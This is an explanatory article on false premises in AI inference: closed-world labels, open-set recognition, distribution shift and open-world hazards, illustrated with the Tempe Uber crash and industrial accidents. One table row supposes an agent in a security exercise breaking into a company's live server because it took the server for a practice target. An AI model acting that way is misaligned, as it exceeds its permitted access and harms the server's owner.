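# Inappropriate assumptions in AI inference about uncontrolled environments and unmodelled systems

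## What an AI system takes for granted when it draws an inference

An artificial intelligence (AI) system draws a conclusion about a new case by combining what it observes with a model, an internal description of how some part of the world works. The conclusion also depends on premises, such as that the object in front of the camera belongs to a category in the model, or that the other cars at a junction have human drivers. Engineers can often make such premises true in a factory or a laboratory, but they mostly cannot on a public road, in a hospital or on the internet. When a premise fails there, the system's output may look the same as before. An assumption is inappropriate when the conclusion depends on it, it is false or unsupported where people use the system, and nothing checks it.

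### From a sample to a working model

Most current AI systems contain a trained model. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, described a small example, a program that he and other researchers built to judge the health of streams. The mix of insect species in a stream reveals which pollutants have been in the water, so biologists collect insects with a net and photograph them in a laboratory. The program then identifies the species in each photograph.

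Developers begin by fitting the model to a sample. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or wider biological groups). A fitting algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the names it produces agree with the experts' labels as closely as it can manage. In symbols, given n photographs x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, the algorithm looks for parameters θ that make the average loss

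(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer for photograph i and L measures how wrong that answer is. Next comes a test on held-out cases, which are labelled examples from the same source that the algorithm did not see during fitting. The insect classifier had an accuracy of about 90%. After that the developers fix the parameters and run the model on new inputs for which nobody has the right answer.

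A held-out test estimates how well a model will do on more cases from the same source as the sample, but it gives no information about other cases. For a model that identifies freshwater insects caught in a net, those could include many of the roughly 1,200 species in the United States and 76,000 worldwide, as well as leaves and trash.

### Inference and the environment

Inference means drawing a conclusion about a new case from a model, and the word covers two activities. In the first, a computer runs a trained network once, for example to name the species in a photograph. In the second, an AI agent reasons about its situation in steps. An agent is an AI system, often built on a language model, that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. It may read an error message, conclude that a file is missing, and create the file. A wrong premise spoils only one answer when a network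 runs once, but it can carry into every later step of an agent's work.

The environment is everything outside the AI system that affects its inputs or is affected by its outputs. A chessboard is a controlled environment because the rules fix what can be on it and how it can change. In an uncontrolled environment, the developers can neither fix nor list the contents and changes in advance. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "open context" for much the same thing, an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour for each possible set of conditions. They add that conditions drift, so even a good specification goes out of date. An environment can also be less controlled than it seems. The insect laboratory is tightly controlled, but its specimens come from a stream, which is not.

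An AI system's environment can contain unmodelled systems, which are machines, organisations or processes that interact with the AI system but are not included in its model or its tests. Rueß and Burton give the example of a self-driving car in heavy traffic, among human drivers and automated cars from other manufacturers that follow different norms of behaviour. Together, the cars can form a larger system that no manufacturer designed and that each has little control over. Developers respond to the openness of the world partly by declaring an operational design domain, which states the conditions they designed an automated system for.

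### Why no model is complete

The premises behind an inference cannot all be written down, because no list of preconditions for an action is complete. This is called the qualification problem. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, encountered it when he tried to express common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Somebody can always think of another condition, and the rule becomes almost impossible to apply as conditions are added.

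McCarthy illustrates the problem with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. A solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't rule out. If the puzzle-setter forbids bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and when told the official solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. People easily dismiss such ideas, and McCarthy wanted a formal rule for dismissing them. Under his rule, called circumscription, a reasoner concludes that the only things preventing the use of the boat are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand.

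Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of facts also follows from any larger set that contains it. Circumscription lacks this property. If we add the fact that the boat leaks, we can no longer conclude that it will get everyone across, although the original facts are all still true. Every conclusion reached by circumscription therefore assumes that the known facts include all the relevant ones. Convention guarantees this in a puzzle, but outside puzzles, McCarthy wrote, circumscription is only "a rule of conjecture".

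McCarthy thought that assigning the sea monster a very small probability comes too late, because people settle on the normal reading of the situation before they consider monsters at all. The monster therefore usually has no place in the sample space, the set of possibilities over which one distributes probability. The statistician Leonard Savage had raised a similar concern in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his terms, a person making a decision reasons within a "small world", a simplified description that ignores most of the distinctions between states of the real or "grand" world. The reasoning may be faultless even when the small world omits the distinction that decides the outcome. Savage had no general principle for choosing a good small world and regarded the choice as a matter of judgement and experience.

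For a long time AI research could ignore this question, because its programs worked in small worlds that their models described completely. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) calls the years from 1958 to 1984 the period of known knowns. Programs played chess or stacked toy blocks, and more computation could resolve any uncertainty. From about 1980 researchers took on problems with known unknowns, such as medical diagnosis, where the model has a variable for the disease but the value is unknown. An unknown unknown is an aspect of the world for which the model has no variable. Horvitz (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, had already asked how computational agents could prosper despite "inescapable incompleteness in sensing, reasoning, and representation".

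Dietterich gives two reasons why nobody can simply build the complete model. One is the qualification problem, for which his example is a car engine that starts only if there is no potato in the tail pipe. It has a mirror image, the ramification problem: nobody can list all the consequences of an action either. The other reason would hold even if such lists were possible. Machine-learning theory, very roughly summarised, gives

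error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

so a model of everything would need an enormous quantity of data before its answers were any good.

The data have since become enormous, which weakens the second reason but not the first. In the 2024 talk, Dietterich draws four nested regions: the task, the modelled universe that the system can represent, the universe known to its designers, and the possible universe, which is presumably unlimited. In a narrow program such as the insect classifier, the modelled universe is no larger than the task. In large language models, he says it covers nearly the whole known universe, but he warns that what such a model has learned may be unreliable. In both cases, the outermost region remains outside the modelled universe.

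### When an assumption becomes inappropriate

If every model is incomplete, every inference assumes something. The three conditions in the definition identify the assumptions worth objecting to. All three were present in an industrial accident that involved no machine learning, the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, which Leveson (2026) analyses in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets, and the procedure was to warm it with liquid ethylbenzene.

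The conclusion that warming was safe depended on the premise that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst. Scientific tests had once established this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and the premise was no longer true. Nobody repeated the tests, although the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed. Gas built up faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

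All three conditions matter. A false premise does no harm if no decision depends on it, and it gets caught if somebody tests it with each new batch of catalyst. A premise that happens to be true still counts as "unsupported" if nobody had grounds to rely on it, because relying on luck eventually fails. Moerdijk also shows that support for a premise can become outdated, since the original engineers had good evidence, but for a different catalyst.

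AI systems also make errors that don't come from inappropriate assumptions, and these need different remedies. One kind is chance error, which occurs even when a model performs as its test predicted. With 90% accuracy, the insect classifier will misname about one in ten specimens of the 54 species it can name, and a biologist can allow for that. If a specimen belongs to any other species, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, and the 90% figure doesn't show how often this will happen.

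In a hardware fault, a part stops meeting its specification, as when a camera fails. But a system can also go wrong while its sensors work, by assuming that their readings show what is really there. Rueß and Burton give the examples of a manhole cover that produces a false radar reflection and a lens flare that distorts a video image. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander through this kind of mistake. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) recounts that the lander's software misread sensor noise as a sign that the craft had reached the ground, though each component met its specified requirements.

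In a deliberate attack, somebody chooses the input or alters the system to make it fail. Dietterich lists cyberattack, operator error and badly specified goals separately from errors in the model and from aspects of the world that the model omits. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* also separates sensor failures from changes in the world. In practice the categories overlap, because attackers often succeed by finding a premise that nobody checks. The defenders then have to address both the attack and the unchecked premise.

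### Who makes the assumption

"The system assumed" is convenient shorthand, but it can hide the fact that the designers often made the assumption. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which control-room feedback indicated that a valve had moved when it had not. The signal showed that power had reached the valve, and someone had assumed that a valve with power would move.

Other assumptions are built into the mathematics, and perhaps nobody chose them. The last step of a standard classifier turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one across the listed kinds. If the list has 54 kinds, a photograph of a leaf gets 54 probabilities, with none left for "none of these". Fitting the classifier by minimising its average error on past cases also makes sense only if future cases are like them.

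An agent can also state an assumption in its own reasoning, for example that the account it is about to delete is a test account. Stated assumptions are the easiest to find because a supervisor can read them. But stating an assumption does not verify it, and an agent may rely on many others that it never states. For programs that do not reason in sentences, McCarthy's approach is still useful. He recommended treating the program as if it believed certain sentences and studying how those ascribed beliefs change over time.

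### A controller and its picture of the process

Safety engineers met the same difficulty when studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem, and her 2004 paper takes four requirements from earlier systems theory. A controller, whether a person or a computer, needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of it. This process model contains the current values of the relevant variables, the required relations among them, and the ways the process can change. The number of variables ranges from one or two for a thermostat to a great many for air traffic control.

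The controller acts on the process model, and feedback keeps the model up to date. Accidents can occur when the model doesn't match the process. According to Leveson, this happens because the model was wrong from the start or because feedback was incorrect, missing or late. People who supervise automation also need a model of the automation itself, which can also be wrong. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia wanted the radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with an R. The pilot typed R into the flight computer, where the letter stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

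A mismatch of this kind is easy to find after an accident, which is a reason for some caution about the theory. Leveson herself lists seven explanations for how the pilot's intention led to the wrong turn at Cali, from crew procedure to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and holds that preventing the next accident requires all of them. The process model explains what went wrong in the cockpit, but it doesn't identify who should have prevented it.

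### Reliability and safety

Reliability and safety are different properties, though engineers often speak as if improving one improved the other. Reliability is the probability that a component will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from harm, and it is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. Engineers can therefore measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but to judge whether it is safe they need to know the plant it will be used in.

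Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which the control computer worked as specified. The computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. The catalyst happened to have just been added, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, with the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

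Every component, including the software, did what its specification required, and a second, identical computer would have done the same. The instruction was based on the assumption that making no further changes is a safe response to a fault. That is reasonable for most of the process, but false between adding the catalyst and starting the water flow. The specification lacked a requirement to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

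Proof has the same limit as reliability. Rueß and Burton consider an automatic emergency brake, EB, and a set S of road states that its engineers know to be safe. The safety task then reduces to showing that braking from any state in S leads to a state in S, written EB(S) ⊆ S. Even a flawless proof covers only the states that somebody thought to include in S.

Seven assumptions account for much of what goes wrong when AI systems leave controlled settings:

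| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Every kind of thing is already on the list | A classifier for 54 kinds of stream insect gives one of those names to a species outside them. |
| Deployment data resemble training data | A model fitted to X-rays from one hospital reads images from another hospital's scanner. |
| A good test score means that the model learned the right rule | A network recognises cows by the grass behind them, until a cow stands on a beach. |
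| The model leaves out nothing that matters | A car's controller plans a sharp turn and has no variable for a flat tyre. |
| The world does not react to the prediction | A navigation service predicts an empty side street, and the drivers it sends there fill it. |
| Other automated systems are absent, passive or independent | Two makers' automated cars meet at a junction, and each waits for the other to go. |
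| A real environment is a simulation | An agent in a security exercise breaks into a company's live server, having concluded that it is a practice target. |

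## Assuming that every kind of thing is already on the list

The closed-world assumption is that anything missing from a system's list of facts or kinds is false or does not exist. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined it for databases that answer questions by logical deduction. In his example, an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so a user concludes that the flight doesn't connect those cities, although the database doesn't explicitly record that.

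In Reiter's definition, wherever the database DB cannot prove a positive fact P(c), we add the negation of that fact. Answers then come from the enlarged set

DB ∪ {¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c)}

where ¬ means "not" and ⊬ means "does not prove". Suppose a school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and its database records that a and b teach a certain pupil. Somebody asks which teachers do not teach her. Ordinary logic gives no names, because no record states that anyone doesn't. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d.

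The convention saves a lot of writing, since an airline would otherwise have to record every pair of cities that each flight does not connect. But it requires, in Reiter's words, "no gaps in our knowledge". If the school hasn't found out whether c teaches the pupil, the missing entry still counts as a statement that c does not. Partial knowledge can also produce a contradiction. If a database records only that somebody is in Boston or Vancouver, neither location can be proved, so both count as false, which contradicts the record. Reiter thought that most applications warranted the assumption. An airline has good grounds for it because the airline creates the flights it lists, but nobody has that kind of control over what appears on a road.

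Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, later distinguished this rule from domain closure, the assumption that only the individuals in the database exist. An image classifier's fixed list of labels is closer to domain closure, except that it lists kinds of things rather than individuals. Machine-learning researchers tend to call both assumptions a closed world.

### How a classifier builds it in

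The function that turns a classifier's scores s, one for each listed kind, into probabilities is called softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the list contains mayfly, stonefly and caddisfly, and a photograph gets scores of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the photograph shows a dragonfly or a bottle cap but gets the same scores, the classifier still returns "mayfly" with a probability of about 0.94.

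The raw scores might have given some warning, but softmax uses only the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −5, −8 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor. A photograph that strongly resembles a mayfly and one that barely resembles anything on the list can therefore both get a 94% probability of being a mayfly.

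We can read the 0.94 as a conditional probability, the chance that the insect is a mayfly given that it is one of the three. The probability that a biologist wants is

P(mayfly | photo) = P(mayfly | photo, on the list) × P(on the list | photo)

Softmax gives the probability of each label given that the photograph shows a listed insect, and in effect it treats that condition as certain. If only half of the photographs like this one show a listed insect, the correct probability is about 0.47.

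In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Warden describes what users see when they show a classifier an object outside its categories. At Jetpac, he and his colleagues gave people a phone running a network that could name the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. When people pointed it at a plate, it returned "toilet seat", because the categories included no plates and a toilet was the closest white circular object. It labelled faces "oxygen mask" or "seat belt", because it had no label for people and most of the training photographs of masks and belts had faces in them. An app for diagnosing plant diseases reported crop damage when pointed at a computer keyboard.

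Warden lists difficulties with the obvious repair, which is to add an "unknown" category. Somebody has to choose its training examples from an almost limitless supply of images. If they include a dog breed that looks nearly identical to a listed one, the classifier will label as "unknown" many pictures of the listed breed that it previously classified correctly. He has had more success restricting how people use the classifier, for instance by first running a simpler model that checks whether the picture contains a leaf. Such restrictions make the closed-world assumption closer to true, which is often easier than doing without it.

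### Open-set recognition

Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). At the time, researchers tested almost all vision models only on kinds of object in the training data, according to *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024). In open-set recognition, the test also includes kinds nobody listed in advance, and the model has to name objects of the known kinds and reject the others.

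The 2013 paper measures the danger with a quantity called open-space risk. Imagine each photograph as a point in a space whose axes are features of the image. The training examples occupy a few regions, and the space far from all of them is open space, O. Let f(x) be 1 wherever a recogniser would answer "stonefly" and 0 elsewhere. Then

open-space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where S is a large ball that contains both the open space and the stonefly examples. The ratio is the share of the "stonefly" territory for which there is no evidence. A classifier with one flat boundary assigns everything on one side of it to stoneflies, however far away, so its open-space risk is close to 1 even if it makes no errors on held-out photographs. A recogniser that accepts only near copies of its training examples has almost no open-space risk but misses most stoneflies. Scheirer and colleagues therefore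 proposed minimising a weighted sum of open-space risk and ordinary error.

This picture assumes that unfamiliar things lie far from familiar ones. In *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, Scheirer (2024) still holds that they typically do, and that known data therefore give no basis for generalising to novel data. But Dietterich found that a trained network placed many images of novel kinds among its clusters of known ones, which limits any method for flagging unfamiliar inputs. In 2011, a simple estimate for his group's stream-insect classifier gave an equal error rate of 20%, the threshold at which it would reject a fifth of the listed insects and accept a fifth of the unlisted ones. He considered the classifier unusable until the group had dealt with the problem.

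Open-set recognition concerns unknown unknowns. If an insect classifier gives mayfly and stonefly a probability of 0.5 each, the species is a known unknown, because the right answer is probably on its list and the even split reflects the uncertainty. A dragonfly is an unknown unknown if dragonflies are not on the list, and the probabilities may not reflect any uncertainty. The entomologists who trained the classifier would still recognise a dragonfly. Developers can add what they already know about, so it matters whether something is unknown to the software, to its developers or to everybody.

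### New objects and new behaviour

Adding more objects to the list helps only if the missing item is an object, and Scheirer also counts novel activities and interactions as a source of error. Dietterich gives the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, as an example of an object that would be new to an automated car. He also imagines an elephant with wings, a new combination of familiar parts. A typical classifier would ignore the wings and label it "elephant", because its features respond to what is familiar in the image.

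Both sorts of novelty occur on ordinary roads. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,000 driving scenes containing 206 classes of object that common driving datasets leave out. These include uncommon objects, such as open manhole covers, cement blocks and tangled wires, and common objects in an odd form, such as a bicycle hanging from the back of a car. Even if a detector labels that bicycle correctly, a self-driving car's planning software could wrongly predict that it will move like a bicycle with a rider. Besides its list of objects, driving software often has a second list of what each kind of object is likely to do.

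### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road without a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

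The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its previously tracked positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could project their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

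| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
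| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Until the last line, the software predicted that she would stay where she was each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane. She was walking across the road the whole time, and the positions the software did not use would have shown this.

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By then, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could not have prevented the collision. In such cases it was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

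The list already included pedestrians, so a longer list of objects would not have helped. The NTSB attributes the misclassification and the wrong predicted path to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was. She was also walking beside a bicycle, an unusual combination of two listed kinds, which may be partly why the labels kept changing.

The software had the "none of these" category that Warden's network lacked, but it relied on the false assumption that unidentified objects stay still. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) describes a detector that assigns unfamiliar objects to broad categories, such as animal or debris, instead of a single "unknown" label, because a car should yield to an unknown animal but drive around unknown debris. Such a detector would not have predicted where the woman was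 going, but it might have kept a planner from treating her as debris.

Uber's staff knew that people sometimes crossed mid-block, but its software didn't allow for it. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way, and their training covered it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing mid-block among a person's possible goals and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, and because it tested a whole new version, the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

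The software's error was also only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to counter the complacency that automation encourages, all of which the NTSB traced to a poor safety culture. They also included the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency brake, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants that Volvo simulated with ideal sensors. The closed list explains why the car failed to predict the pedestrian's path, but that error led to her death only because the checks that should have caught it failed or were missing.

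### Models that accept any label

Many newer models learn from images and text collected across the internet and accept labels in ordinary language, so they don't seem to have a fixed list. *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys this "open-vocabulary" approach as an alternative to the closed-set assumption. A typical model converts the image and each candidate label into strings of numbers and picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the image's. A user can add "kangaroo" to the candidates without retraining the model.

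Someone still has to write the list of labels these classifiers choose from. To test what happens when the correct label is missing, Miller and colleagues ran six such classifiers twice on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the correct label removed, so that every answer in the second run was an error. They then looked for a confidence threshold to separate the correct answers from these errors. Thresholds that kept 95% of the correct answers also accepted so many errors that roughly half of the accepted answers were wrong. Thresholds strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct rejected about nine in ten of the correct ones. The correct label was missing unusually often in this experiment, so a larger share of the accepted answers would be correct where unlisted objects are rarer. Making the list longer did not solve the problem, because the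 models then confused more of the labels with one another.

Those models are now old, and newer ones can write a free description without a list of candidates. The software that checks the description can still rely on a list, though. *CLOSE* (2026) describes a checker that looks for objects in a caption that are not in the picture. It reports that, on 500 images, checking against a fixed vocabulary removed every false object in that vocabulary. But the captioning model rewrote some of them in words the checker did not cover, and false objects outside the vocabulary rose from 153 to 210. A much larger vocabulary cut the total number of false objects from 312 to 9, but also removed 24% of the real objects.

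A model that describes a scene in free text can also replace something unfamiliar with something ordinary. In examples from *RiskCueBench* (2026), Google's Gemini described a video of a car sliding out of control on snow as a routine junction with a yellow taxi, and a video of wrong-way driving as an empty parking garage. These examples show that a model can fail to report an event even when it has the words to describe it. They are selected failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common the error is.

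Driving systems must also recognise unfamiliar things quickly and from a distance. *COOOL* (2024) is a set of 200 dashcam videos of hazards, including kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that many of the hazards cover less than 50 by 50 pixels when the driver starts to react. A large language model may also be too slow to keep up with a car's planning software. Xia and colleagues found that general models handled unusual objects better than specialised models did, but handled common objects worse, and combined the two.

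The best evidence for the objection comes from robotics. *RoboHarness* (2026) compares ways of picking up 100 objects in simulation. One policy trained on a few hours of robot demonstrations succeeded with 61, while systems built on general image-and-language models, with no robot training data, succeeded with 68 to 86. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot model with extra pretraining scored 83.3% on a long task after the researchers replaced every object with an unseen kind, compared with 46.6% for a model without the extra pretraining. Broad training evidently helps with unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't guarantee success. In *Failing Forward* (2026), a policy trained only on successful demonstrations succeeded in 10.7% to 16.0% of trials on tasks with unseen objects or clutter. Adding corrected failures to its training raised the rate to between 41% and 55%, and the paper's own method,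 which uses failure data to guide the policy, reached 48% to 64%.

New behaviour looks harder, though the evidence is mixed. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) demonstrates a robot following the instruction to "approach" an object, an action almost absent from the model's manipulation data, but gives no success rate for it. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) includes a more exact test, in which only the number of repetitions is new. Its training demonstrations show a robot shaking a pepper pot once and three times, and the test requires two shakes. Several policies that had coped well with new shapes and colours did badly on tasks of this kind, apparently because they lost count.

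Developers could add demonstrations of two shakes, and that particular failure would probably disappear. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts that training can fix any finite number of failures, so no collection of them can prove errors inevitable. It bases its case instead on the unlimited range of situations and tasks in an open world. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often errors will occur. The paper allows that they can become rare where people constrain the tasks and surroundings tightly enough.

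## Assuming that deployment data resemble training data

A classifier can include every relevant category and still fail, because the cases it is given in use may look different from its training data, occur in different proportions or have different correct answers. Developers usually assume instead that the training cases and the cases in use are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Most research in machine learning assumes a fixed distribution, according to *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The paper gives the example of a spam filter for which this assumption fails, because a company trains it on mail that its current users received and then installs it for a new user, who gets different mail.

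### What a held-out score proves

When the premise is true, a held-out test works like an opinion poll. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy and â the share of n held-out cases that it gets right. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

P(|â − a| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 held-out cases and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2 exp(−5), or about 0.013, so the test score has at most about a 1.3% chance of being more than five percentage points off. This holds for any classifier, including one whose workings nobody understands, as long as nobody used the test cases to build or choose it. Few guarantees in AI require so few assumptions, which helps explain why the field relies on held-out tests.

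The premise requires the test photographs to be independent and to come from the same distribution as the photographs met in use. If the 1,000 photographs show only 50 insects, 20 times each, they are not independent, and the test is much less precise than the formula implies. If they come from a different distribution, the formula still holds, but a is the accuracy on that distribution rather than the accuracy in use. Testing on a million such photographs would measure that accuracy more precisely but would not correct the mismatch.

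### Three ways for the data to change

Each case consists of an input x, such as an email, and a correct answer y, such as "spam" or "wanted". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination, and we can split it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Researchers name the kinds of shift after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of right answers for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. The new user of the spam filter is an architect who gets a lot of mail about concrete, which the earlier users seldom got, but she would agree with them about which messages are spam.

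In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the examples within each class look the same as before, so P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. Suppose the architect's address has leaked, and four-fifths of her mail is spam, compared with half of everyone else's. Her spam still reads like other people's spam, and her wanted mail like other people's wanted mail.

In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input has a different right answer. A shop's newsletter is spam to most of the earlier users, but not to the architect, who subscribed to it. This shift can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone, since her mailbox could contain exactly the same messages as theirs.

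Real data often combine all three kinds of shift. Developers also create shifts on purpose, usually for good reasons. Dietterich's stream-insect sample contained the same number of specimens of each taxon, which gave the program enough examples of the rare ones. Taxa are not equally common in real streams, so a classifier trained on that sample is subject to label shift from its first use.

### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

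Label shift can ruin a test's usefulness without affecting its accuracy. Suppose a medical test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it raises an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease and raises none for 90% of those who don't. If developers try it on 1,000 people, half of whom are ill, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct.

A clinic then uses it on 1,000 people of whom ten are ill. It correctly raises an alarm for nine of them, but also for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of people who are ill,

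share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The test classifies 90% of people correctly in both places, so its reported accuracy would not change. At the clinic, a test that always came back negative would be 99% accurate.

If only the proportions have changed and we know the new ones, the correction is easy. For a person with an alarm, the odds of illness in the trial were 9 to 1. We multiply them by the new odds of illness before testing (1 to 99) and divide by the old ones (1 to 1), which gives odds of 1 to 11, or the same 8%.

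In real populations, sensitivity and specificity may change too. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The software had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and from these figures the formula gives the reported share of correct alarms, 14.5%. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, at 7.0% against 0.7%. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, a larger share of the older patients' alarms would have been correct. Instead, only 13.7% were correct, against 22.9% for the younger patients, because specificity was 99.2% in the younger group and 67.8% in the older one. Adjusting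 the forecast only for how common sepsis was in each group would therefore have made it worse.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues asked how large the error of a trained classifier can become in a new setting. They call the original setting the source domain, S, and the new one the target domain, T. Let H be the set of rules that the learning method can choose from. For every rule h in H,

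ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate in the new domain, which we want to know. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate in the old domain, which we can estimate with a held-out test.

The middle term measures only the differences between the two sets of inputs that affect the rules in H. If two spam rules from H disagree on 2% of the old mail and 12% of the new, the difference is ten percentage points, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest such difference for any pair of rules in H. This distance can be estimated without spam labels by training another classifier to tell old messages from new ones. The better that classifier does, the greater the distance.

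The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two domains that any single rule can achieve. If the architect wants newsletters that everyone else calls spam, no single rule can satisfy both her and the other users, so λ is large. The developers can't measure λ because they don't have labelled cases from the new domain.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In the new domain, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate exceeds the one in the old domain by at most ½ d(S, T). In the old domain, the two disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With an old error of 5%, a ½ d(S, T) of 10% and a λ of 4%, the new error is at most 19%.

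The true figure may be much lower, since 19% is only an upper limit. The bound is hard to use for numerical estimates because the full theorem adds a term for estimating the distance from a finite sample. For rules of moderate complexity (a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure, of 1,000), getting that term below ten percentage points takes tens of millions of unlabelled examples from each domain. Large neural networks are far more complex. The bound is more useful for showing which sources of error a held-out test can miss, because the test measures only one of the bound's three terms.

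### What unlabelled data cannot guarantee

A hospital that installs an AI system has plenty of its own patient records, but nobody has marked them with the right answers. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without further assumptions, no method can be guaranteed to adapt a system using such records alone.

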